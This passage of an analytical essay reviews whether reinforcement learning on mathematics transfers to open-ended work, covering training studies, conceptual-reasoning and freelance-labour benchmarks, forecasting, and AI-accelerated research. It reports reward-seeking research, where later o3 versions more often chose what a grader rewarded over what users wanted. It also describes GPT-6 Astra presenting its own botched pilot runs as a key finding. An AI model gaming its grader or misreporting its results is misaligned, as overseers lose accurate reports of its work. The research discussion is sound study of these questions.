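The RLVR copy did improve on the other three. Its programming score rose from 29.7 to 40.6 and its science score from 42.6 to 57.7, but its healthcare exam score rose only from 37.6 to 40.2. Training on mathematics therefore helped more with tasks that require calculation or step-by-step reasoning than with tasks that require factual knowledge.

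A program can mark the answers to all eight tests outside mathematics, including those about conversation and instructions. None of them is strictly open-ended, so the study can't show whether training on mathematics improves work that takes judgement to score.

### Why imitation did worse

The SFT copy learned nearly as much mathematics as the RLVR copy but got worse on all four tests in the table. It scored 2.3 on HaluEval, far below what a model would get by guessing whether something is true, so it probably failed to answer in the form the test required.

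The trained copies' replies to a request for a resignation email may show what went wrong. Huan and colleagues compared each reply, token by token, with what the base model would most likely have written. The RLVR copy differed at 14 tokens and the SFT copy at 158. Many of the SFT copy's differences were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a long calculation but not in a resignation email.

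RLVR can only reinforce text that the model already writes some of the time, so it tends to change the model less than SFT does. SFT trains the model to imitate another model's text, even if it would never have written anything similar itself. If this explanation is right, the SFT copy was damaged by the training method rather than by the mathematics.

The researchers found a similar pattern among existing models. All nine models trained with SFT had a negative index on the non-reasoning tests, while five of the six trained with RL had a positive one. The exception, DAPO-Qwen-32B, was the largest of the six and had an index of −6.8%.

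This comparison is less convincing than the experiment because all the RL models started as base models, whereas seven of the nine SFT models started from versions already trained to follow instructions. A base model has a lot of room to improve at answering questions, while a model that already does it well can more easily get worse.

### Law, medicine and finance

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models trained with reinforcement learning with their versions from before that training. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and what the paper calls knowledge-intensive reasoning (medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables).

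Models trained on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.08 percentage points on mathematics and 5.82 on programming. Their scores on knowledge-intensive tests barely changed, falling by an average of 0.27 points.

Individual models varied widely around the average. OREAL-7B and STILL-3-1.5B had both trained on mathematics, but OREAL-7B lost 0.41 points there and gained 8.44 on everything else, while STILL-3-1.5B gained 4.31 there and lost 1.33 elsewhere. The models had different starting points, data and training methods, so it is hard to say what caused these differences.

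Hu and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment, in which they trained three copies of a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from one of the three fields. The copy trained on mathematics improved at mathematics and programming but got worse on the knowledge-intensive tests. The copy trained on programming also got worse on those tests.

Part of the explanation may be that these tests require facts. Practicing algebra doesn't teach a model which drug treats a disease or how a court interprets a contract. This explanation also fits the small gain that Huan and colleagues found on healthcare exams. Failure to improve on a medical exam is therefore weaker evidence against a general reasoning ability than failure to improve at spotting bad arguments would be.

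The researchers attribute the result to the structure of the reasoning in each field. Mathematics and programming both proceed by exact steps, so habits from one are useful in the other, while a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence from a long document. If they are right, mathematical training should transfer even less to most open-ended work, which usually has less structure than a legal benchmark with a fixed answer.

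Transfer in the opposite direction was stronger. Existing models that had trained on knowledge-intensive material gained an average of 21.40 points on mathematics and 12.16 on programming. These averages come from at most four models, because only four of the 18 had trained on anything other than mathematics and programming. But in the experiment, too, the copy that practised knowledge-intensive problems got significantly better at mathematics.

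That copy got worse on knowledge-intensive tests, even though it had practised that kind of work. Hu and colleagues suggest that knowledge-intensive subjects differ too much from one another for practice in one to help in the next. Fino1-8B, an existing model trained on finance, fell from 64% to 48% at checking claims against tables. Hu and colleagues also suggest that loosely structured reasoning includes the elements of mathematical reasoning, which would explain the gain in mathematics.

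A simpler possibility is that small models already have mathematical ability that they don't use reliably, and almost any reinforcement learning can bring it out. If so, we can learn little from the gain in mathematics about what the two kinds of reasoning have in common. The next experiment provides some evidence for this possibility.

### Changing the questions and the reward separately

Training on mathematics usually uses different questions from training on conversation, and it usually scores the model's answers with a verifier instead of a reward model. When the two kinds of training produce different results, either difference could be the reason.

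In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of question source and scoring method. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model, with the same algorithm and 5,000 questions each, changing only those two factors. The reward model scored answers without being given the correct ones.

The mathematics test was MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The conversation tests were AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a language model judge compares the tested model's reply to an open-ended request with another model's reply. The score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. AlpacaEval adjusts this score for length because judges tend to prefer longer replies.

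| Training questions | What scored the answers | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many fields, mostly science | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many fields, mostly science | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
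| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The copy trained on mathematics with a verifier became much better at conversation. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 4.3 to 29.9, a gain 45% as large as the one from chat training. On Arena-Hard, its gain was 71% as large. Taken at face value, these results are the best evidence so far that training on mathematics improves open-ended work.

Chat training was still much better for conversation, and it improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did (79.2 against 79.8). Mathematics training with a verifier had a clearer advantage on the harder AIME problems, where it scored 14.3 against 11.7 for chat training, but that is a difference of only two or three problems out of 90.

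Neither the questions nor the reward alone explains the gap in conversation. When Yin and colleagues replaced the verifier with the reward model, AlpacaEval scores rose by only 4.4 points on the mathematics questions, but by 12.7 points on questions from many fields. Solutions to a competition problem differ little in how pleasant or useful they are. With a verifier, scores stayed low whatever the questions. General-Reasoner-4B, another model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions from many fields and reached only 30.3.

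The comparison favors chat training in one respect. The reward model and the judge are both meant to predict which reply people would prefer, so chat training optimizes almost directly for what AlpacaEval measures. Yin and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with a different judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gave much lower scores: 8.9 for training on mathematics and 21.9 for training on chat. The order was the same, but the gap fell from 31 points to 13. A score of 29.9 is therefore mainly useful for comparing copies under the same judge, and is little indication of how good the replies were.

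### Learning to hold a conversation

A base model given a question may answer it, but it may also continue with more questions, imitate a web page, or never stop, and a judge will rightly give those replies low scores. Any training that rewards the model for answering the question and then stopping should raise its score, and training on mathematics problems does this. Some of the rise from 4.3 to 29.9 could therefore come from learning to answer and stop, rather than from mathematical skill.

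Several of the results fit this explanation. Copies trained with a verifier all scored between about 30 and 36 on AlpacaEval, whether they had practised mathematics or many fields. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base started higher, at 14.2, but reached only 35.6 after training on mathematics. Chat training with just 1,000 questions raised the score to 34.8, and more chat questions raised it to 46.4 and then 61.2. Nearly any reinforcement learning seems to provide an initial improvement, while further improvement seems to require practice with open-ended requests.

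The programming scores also suggest that base models do worse than they could. The 8-billion-parameter base model solved 33% of a set of short programming exercises, while the 4-billion-parameter one solved 59%. The larger model is unlikely to have had less programming ability. After training on mathematics, which included almost no programming, the larger model solved 87%.

One result counts against this explanation. Yin and colleagues also trained a copy of the model by SFT on 5,000 conversations, which should have taught it to converse, but its AlpacaEval score fell to 2.6. Its MATH500 score also fell, from 71.6 to 46.2, so the training seems to have damaged the model in general. We therefore can't conclude much from this result about the value of learning the conversational form.

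A better test is to train a model on mathematics after it has learned to converse. Yin and colleagues did this with the copy that had trained on chat:

| | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| After chat training | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| After further training on mathematics | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

The further training made the model slightly better at mathematics, but its AlpacaEval score fell by nine points and its Arena-Hard score hardly changed. Once the model could hold a conversation, training on mathematics no longer made it better at conversation and may have made it worse. This suggests that much of the original 25.6-point rise came from learning to answer at all.

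This result comes from a single run, though, and the model's MATH500 score rose by only 1.2 points in the second stage. A model that learns little new mathematics has little to transfer, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from training on mathematics that is new to the model.

Training in the opposite order also showed no extra benefit. A copy trained on mathematics first and chat second scored 48.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 61.2 for chat training alone, and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 79.4. However, it had the best mathematics scores of any 4-billion-parameter copy. A developer can therefore get both abilities by training on both, but these results give no reason to expect mathematics training to replace chat training.

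### Whether the training adds ability or brings it out

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a base model can already do, it is less surprising that chat training improves its mathematics. The base model has already learned a great deal of mathematics, and it may only need to learn to work through a question carefully and give an answer. A reward model that scores careful replies higher would reinforce this behavior.

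But Yin and colleagues found that the improvement went beyond presentation. Before training, 26.6% of the base model's answers on MATH500 contained a reasoning error, while only 1.8% had correct reasoning but were badly formatted. The share with reasoning errors fell to 19.6% after training on mathematics with a verifier, and to 20.0% after training on chat.

They also measured the chance that at least one of several attempts at an AIME problem is right. A model that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. Training that only made the model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find might raise the 5% to 50%, but it would raise the 81% by much less, and it wouldn't help with problems the model never solves. In the experiment, the chance rose for every number of attempts up to 32, so the trained copies seem to have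 solved some problems that the base model could almost never solve. The base model might still have caught up with more attempts.

If each ability needs its own training, practice in chat should not have improved mathematics nearly as much as practice in mathematics did. Someone who thinks hard mathematics measures a general ability can point to this result, but also has to explain why practice in mathematics did not improve conversation in the copy that could already converse. The view that training brings out existing ability explains both results. It also implies that we learn more from these small experiments about how to use a base model's knowledge than about what mathematics teaches.

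### Why the studies disagree

Huan and colleagues concluded that RL on mathematics generalises well, while Hu and colleagues found that its benefits are mostly limited to similar tasks. The disagreement is partly due to the models they started with. Huan and colleagues used a base model, whereas Hu and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and so had probably already made most of the easy gains.

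Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model that had learned to follow instructions but had not had this training in reasoning. It gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 in the other fields combined, whereas the DeepSeek-based model had gained 3.13 and lost 1.81. They consider the results consistent because mathematics gained about five points more than the other fields in both models. For our question, it matters more that the Llama model improved outside mathematics while the DeepSeek-based model got worse. This difference fits the idea that transfer depends on how much room a model has left for easy improvement, though the two models also differ in size and design.

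The groups also calculated their averages differently. Huan and colleagues gave each test equal weight and used relative gains, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate the average. Hu and colleagues used percentage points and gave more weight to tests with more questions. None of Hu and colleagues' knowledge-intensive tests appears in the Huan study. The closest equivalent there is the healthcare exams, on which scores rose by less than three points.

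Once we allow for these differences, the findings are fairly consistent. Training on mathematics with RL helps with programming, helps little if at all with tests of knowledge, and helps base models with conversation mainly by teaching them to answer.

### Which habits the training reinforces

Recent work on how traits spread during reinforcement learning helps to explain why some habits carry over and others don't. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe evolution. In its simplest form,

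change in a trait's average = Cov(w, z) / (average of w),

where z measures the trait in each attempt, w is how strongly training favors that attempt, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if attempts with more of the trait tend to earn more reward.

Suppose a model checks its work in half of its attempts at mathematics problems, and is right in 60% of the attempts with a check and 40% of those without. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average reward is 0.50 and the covariance between checking and reward is 0.30 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.05. If training favors attempts in proportion to their reward, the share with a check rises by 0.05/0.50 = 0.10, from 50% to 60%. Checking becomes more common because it is associated with right answers, even though it is not rewarded directly. The model may then check its work on other tasks too.

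A model solving a competition problem has no reason to show a habit such as asking a café owner what they want before writing a plan. If no attempt includes the habit, z is always zero, so the covariance is zero too. As *Trait Hitchhiking* points out, a trait that no answer displays can't become more or less common, even if it would correlate with reward. Training on mathematics can therefore reinforce care and persistence, but it can't select for tact or for asking about unstated goals. This agrees with Yin and colleagues' finding that conversation improved most when the training questions left room for replies to differ in the relevant ways.

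The equation predicts what happens to a trait on the training tasks, but not whether the model then shows that trait on other tasks.

### More varied training

If training on mathematics alone isn't enough, developers can add other kinds of tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring how different training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments.

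A toy calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose each kind of task has a trick that works only on that kind, and a general strategy works on all of them but starts out 1,000 times rarer than any trick. Every 1,000 training tasks make whatever works on them twice as common. With 12,000 tasks of a single kind, the trick and the general strategy both double 12 times, so the general strategy remains 1,000 times rarer. With 1,000 tasks of each of 12 kinds, each trick doubles only once, while the general strategy still doubles 12 times. It becomes 4,096 times as common as it was, which makes it about twice as common as any trick.

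The prediction offers some support to people who expect general methods to produce general ability, because it describes conditions under which training would produce that ability. It also suggests that training on mathematics alone may be a poor way to get there, because mathematics has too few kinds of tasks for a general strategy to outperform narrower ones. A trick such as aiming for a short final answer could work on nearly all mathematics problems, even though there are many different kinds.

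But the general strategy need not be a good one. The framework's main example is reward-seeking, which here means working out what the grader will reward and producing that. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, reached a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking can start out much rarer than the alternatives and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. A reward-seeking AI system would do well at mathematics, where the grader rewards correct answers, but might do badly at open-ended work, where a grader can prefer an answer that is merely persuasive.

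Whether training on mathematics improves open-ended work depends on whether lessons from one kind of task carry over to others. In my toy calculation, this means the general strategy has to double on every kind of task. A reader of *Physics of RL* noted that reward-seeking has an advantage only if it transfers between tasks more easily than the model can learn each local skill. Another reader commented that arithmetic probably generalises widely too, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward.

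Evidence that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) produces reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training that the grader would reward one thing while users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training more often chose what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find it. This was a small course project, and its result may reflect differences between the two models' training as much as the effects of RLVR in general.

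### Larger models and longer work

The controlled experiments used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found no sign that larger models transfer better. As size increased within families of existing models, gains grew more in the field of training than in other fields. But their largest model had 32 billion parameters, and frontier developers use far more computing power for reinforcement learning than any of these researchers had.

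The mathematics was also much easier than the work behind the theorems of 2026. Yin and colleagues limited each answer to 3,072 tokens, a few pages of text, and did not let the models reason at length before answering. Bubeck argues that models learn from long proofs how to keep an argument coherent and repair their own mistakes. Models have little chance to learn this from problems they can solve in a few pages, so the experiments hardly test his claim. They are more informative about Hilton's view, but he expected transfer to shrink as the mathematics became more advanced, and the experiments cover only the less advanced mathematics, where he expected it to be greatest.

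The conversation tests also consist of single replies. The judge compares answers without checking whether the advice would work, and neither AlpacaEval nor Arena-Hard requires a model to pursue a goal for weeks. Giving good single replies would be a small part of running a café or choosing a research topic.

A company with a frontier model could test this directly by training two copies with the same amount of computing, replacing the mathematics in one copy's training with other tasks, and asking experts to grade both on open-ended work without knowing which was which. OpenAI has run a similar experiment for a different purpose. It added a small amount of data on beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and awareness of risk, to an otherwise ordinary mixture of reinforcement learning tasks, and compared the result with models that had the same starting point and amount of computing. The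 added data improved behaviour beyond the situations in the training set. This shows that at least some effects of reinforcement learning generalise in a realistic training mixture, but the experiment tested data about how a model should behave and did not measure the contribution of mathematics.

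## How models that solve hard mathematics perform on open-ended work

The small models in these training experiments were far weaker than the ones that proved theorems in 2026. Researchers can only find out how well the strongest models do work that takes judgement by giving them such work and having people assess the results, which they have now done in several fields. Frontier models are improving in most of these fields, very quickly in some, but GPT-6 Astra is not the clear leader outside mathematics, despite its record there.

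### Judging philosophical arguments

Conceptual reasoning is the purest case of open-ended work, because neither an experiment nor a proof can settle its questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks into one score. Most of the researchers work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they built the index with Anthropic. Random guessing scores 0, and the best model on 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 ± 2.1.

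LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) makes up 60% of the index by weight. It contains 560 texts that each defend a position, on subjects such as decision theory and the risks of AI, and 1,461 arguments against them. According to Epoch AI, experts rated each argument on seven dimensions, including centrality, strength and correctness. A model rates the same arguments, and its score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts'. Using ratings of arguments makes it possible to score a model without settling the underlying question, because two philosophers who disagree about free will can still agree that an objection attacks a claim the author never made.

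One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments, so the score largely measures agreement with Cooper. Where two or more people rated the same argument, they agreed with one another much more than models agreed with them, which suggests that Cooper's standards are not eccentric. However, the raters may share a background and a taste in arguments that other philosophers do not share.

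ACCoRD, which carries 20% of the index's weight, tests whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent. For example, the researchers ask one copy of a model how probable A is and another copy how probable it is that both A and B are true. The second probability should never be higher than the first. The index uses 567 such constraints that the researchers checked themselves, out of nearly 14,000 that a model generated. Consistency is necessary for good reasoning but far from sufficient, because consistent beliefs can still be false.

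The remaining 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, each with a right answer. They cover situations where someone has accurately predicted what the model will do, or where the model interacts with copies of itself. The researchers also wrote 130 questions to find out which decisions a model favors where theorists disagree, but left them out of the index.

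We can now see where the estimated ceiling of 91 comes from. The experts' own disagreements limit LMCA to about 85, while a perfect model could get about 100 on the other two:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

Models were already close to the ceiling on DTBench, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly. (Epoch AI puts random guessing at 40%.) On LMCA even the best models remained well below 85. The best models were also well below the ceiling on ACCoRD, which a program can score with a few lines of arithmetic, so scores on DTBench may be higher because it is the easiest of the three, not because its questions have right answers.

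Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash led their companies' other models on many well-known benchmarks, but none was its company's best model on this index. This fits the view that abilities are partly separate, although Fable 5's result is slightly weaker evidence because Opus 5 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused.

Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, so this gap is narrowing. The researchers loosely expect models to approach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. Poor tools or a short memory are unlikely to explain the remaining gap, since a model needs neither tools nor a long memory to rate an argument against a text it has just read. That makes LMCA the cleanest of these measurements of judgement, but it is narrow. A model that is good at criticising arguments may still be poor at philosophy, and the index doesn't yet include the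 quality of the arguments that models write themselves.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, collected 240 finished projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports medians of 11.5 hours of human work and a $200 price per project. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Three trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

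| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best system went from about six acceptable projects to about 99 in roughly a year. In HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*, written when the record was 4.17%, Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI noted that scores had barely moved in six months and did not expect a rapid jump.

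Some of the rise from 4.17% to 15.8% came from improvements to the agents' setup. At launch, agents had a budget of $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that for the July results they had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics chip. A second agent also criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The researchers found that this critic improved the results, because agents tend to overrate their own work. They did not measure how much each change contributed, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the models and how much from their tools.

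The latest jump probably owes more to the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2. If Anthropic tested both under the same conditions, new tools can't explain the difference. Chance can't explain it either, because with 240 projects the 95% interval around 41.3% runs from about 35% to 48%.

The scoring rule helps explain why progress looked so slow and then so fast, because it can make fairly steady improvement on the parts of a project look like stagnation followed by a leap. If a project has ten independent requirements and the client rejects work that fails even one, a model that meets each requirement with probability r completes the project with probability r¹⁰. The automation rate is then 2.4% when r is 69%, 17% when r is 84%, and 41% when r is 91.5%.

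Some independent evidence suggests that the underlying improvement is gradual. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. It found continuous improvement across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few.

### What the freelance projects measure

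AI agents sometimes fail freelance projects for reasons other than poor judgement. When the index launched, 45.6% of the failed projects were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, and 17.6% had technical faults such as empty or corrupt files, with some projects having more than one problem. Sehwag gave the example of a window design that looks attractive but has the wrong dimensions, an error that simple measurement would reveal. Agents did best on some of the most subjective work, and evaluators sometimes preferred their logos to the human ones. This pattern is closer to the opposite of what would be expected if models struggled mainly where nobody can check the answer.

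The projects are also less open-ended than most jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the index and two similar benchmarks and concluded that the tasks were well defined and fairly self-contained. High scores would mean that AI was useful, but not that it could take over a profession. The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, so it doesn't test whether AI can discover that clients dislike the plan they asked for. It also leaves out projects that involve waiting months to see whether the work succeeded.

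Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of their reliability because almost every project failed. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time. Now that the best model passes two projects in five, agreement between evaluators will be a much better test of their reliability.

Replacing the human evaluators with a model works badly. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human decisions about earlier models, which had passed 3.3% of projects. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the three-dimensional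 model supposedly shown in it was a crude lump. A judge has to open the file in the right program to notice this.

The automated judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It can therefore help to compare models, but relying on it would have more than doubled the estimate of how much freelance work they could do. The inflation also appeared only with the newest models. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, suggests a reason to expect more of it. He tested Fable 5.2 before its release and considers it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He finds its remaining weaknesses harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors, which presumably makes them harder for a judge to catch as well.

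### Comparing the work with mathematics scores

GPT-6 Astra is the most useful model for this comparison, because of its record score of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index. Anthropic's table includes its scores on three benchmarks of professional work:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 20.8% | 17.9% | 21.3% | 41.3% | – |
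| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 41.4% | 31.4% | 42.5% | 51.4% | 53.9% |
| Knowledge work (AA-Briefcase), rubric | 52.0% | 61.5% | 61.2% | 66.1% | 61.8% |
| Knowledge work (AA-Briefcase), Elo | 1569 | 1669 | 1800 | 1785 | 1611 |

Astra did slightly better than Fable 5.1 on freelance projects and clearly better on business workflows, but it came last of the five models at knowledge work. It trailed Opus 5.5 by half a point on freelance projects, a difference of one project. No one could have guessed this mix of results from Astra's mathematics record alone.

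Fable 5.2's results also count against a simple separation between mathematical and open-ended ability. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems about black holes and produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. It also more than doubled its predecessor's score on freelance projects. Anthropic may have trained the model directly for both kinds of work, and it chose which benchmarks to publish, but these results show no sign that it had to give up one for the other.

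The last two rows show how much depends on the method of grading. A rubric score is the share of listed criteria that the work meets. Elo, a rating system from chess, comes from head-to-head comparisons, and the chance that a model rated R₁ beats one rated R₂ is

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 have almost the same rubric score, each meeting about three-fifths of the criteria. But Opus 5.5 has an Elo rating 131 points higher, so judges should prefer its work in about 68% of direct comparisons. Either the rubric omits something that matters to the judges, or the judges respond to something that shouldn't matter, such as a confident style. By contrast, two graders who checked a mathematical proof correctly would reach the same verdict.

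Epoch AI also used a rubric to test models on its own work. The leading models averaged 65%, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised their work on every task if an employee had handed it in. This is because a model with a 65% chance of meeting each of the ten requirements would meet all ten only about once in 75 attempts. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that involved judgement or picking up a style from examples. Fable 5.1, for instance, had many samples of Epoch AI's graphics but still produced a chart too crowded to make its point clear.

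The average also understates progress because Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Models will always look some way short of success on a benchmark that drops the tasks they have mastered. Even so, the newer models that Hong tested in November also fell short.

### Running a business

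Running a business requires deciding what to sell, to whom, and when to give up, as well as carrying out workflows. The most direct test so far is the contest in which three frontier models each started five real businesses, but its first results are a poor measure of their business judgment.

All 15 businesses lost money in the first 77 hours, so an agent that did nothing would have beaten all three models. But a sensible founder spends money early in the hope of earning more later, and a score taken after three days penalises that.

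Five businesses per model is also a very small sample. Profits vary widely between businesses for reasons unrelated to who runs them. If s is the standard deviation of profit among businesses run by the same model, the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of s × √(2/5), or about 0.63s. One model would have to be better by roughly 1.2s for us to be confident that the difference was not luck. A longer contest would fix the first problem but not this one. The contest also had no human founders to compare the models with.

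The Stockholm café is easier to interpret because a better memory might have prevented the order of 3,000 gloves without improving the agent's judgement. The agent might still have ordered canned tomatoes that no dish used, because avoiding that mistake required checking the menu as well as its memory.

The gap is narrowing on workflows, where performance rose 20 percentage points between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. There is no trend yet for whole businesses, because the contest began only at the end of November 2026. Until Andon Labs has run it for months with several generations of models, the only evidence will be anecdotal.

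### Forecasting

Forecasts help to separate slow feedback from the lack of an agreed score, two explanations that are mixed together in business results. People can agree on how to score a forecast, but they can't score it until the event has happened.

Suppose an event has a true probability p, and a forecaster gives it probability q. With the squared-error score from the election example, the forecaster's average score is

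p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Part of a forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, comes from uncertainty that even a perfect forecaster cannot avoid. Only the rest reflects skill. Luck can therefore hide large differences in skill over many questions. If an event has a true probability of 50%, a forecaster who gives 50% expects a score of 0.25 and one who gives 64% expects 0.27. On one question, the worse forecaster has an even chance of getting the better score. It would take about 200 independent questions of this kind for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error.

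Researchers can at least ask all 200 questions at once, which isn't possible in tests that involve cafés. A few months later, they have an exact score for every model without using a rubric or a panel of judges.

On ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had an average score of 0.081 in October 2025, and the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). If the superforecasters' probabilities had been exactly right, the difference of 0.02 would mean that the model's probabilities were typically off by about √0.02, or 14 percentage points. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a baseline for measuring progress and don't describe today's best models. At the time, the institute's extrapolation suggested that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

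GPT-4.5 was the best forecaster even though it answered without the long reasoning that had made other OpenAI models much better at mathematics. Skill at competition problems therefore does not explain its lead, which may have come from its broad knowledge of the world.

If today's models match superforecasters but still rate arguments worse than experts do, that would suggest the lack of an agreed way to score answers is a bigger obstacle than slow feedback. If they also remain behind on forecasts, an agreed way to score answers is not enough. Tools would complicate either result, because a forecaster who can read the latest news has an advantage over a better forecaster who can't.

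### AI research

AI companies have begun to measure how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

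The two figures are closer than they look. Google DeepMind's figure implies that AI handled about 12% of code changes alone, and leading a project under supervision is a weaker requirement than working without human help. The figures also measure different things, since a code change may be a single line and a research project may take months.

Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings from its own models. The automated judge of freelance work overstated success by a factor of two to three. If Claude's ratings were inflated as much, which nobody has shown, the true share would be around 10%. The freelance judge was accurate for older models and overstated success only for newer ones, so people need to check even the steep rise since February.

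METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to check the broader claim that AI is speeding up AI research. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, which implies that without AI the pace would have been only about 1.2 times the previous one.

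Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a wide interval for METR's estimate, roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't examine the reasoning in full.

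METR measured the pace of research by how fast models improved, and much of the evidence for that improvement came from tasks with clear answers. The assessment is therefore good evidence that AI helps to build models that are better at such tasks. We can't tell from it whether the researchers, human or AI, or the resulting models have become any better at the open-ended parts of research.

Results are weaker where people have studied those parts directly. Cooper and colleagues quote METR's finding from early 2026 that agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts", although they were exceptionally strong where progress was easy to verify. Their judgment and reliability have probably improved since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, concludes that the abilities that matter for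 AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

GPT-6 Astra, which excels at mathematics, showed poor judgement in one experiment in Epoch AI's test. It had to carry out a small pilot study of other AI models, and it set their token limits so low that 22% of the runs ended before the models could give any answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The program ran and the percentages were presumably right, but a human researcher would have been expected to ask why so many answers were blank.

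## Which features of a task predict where AI does badly

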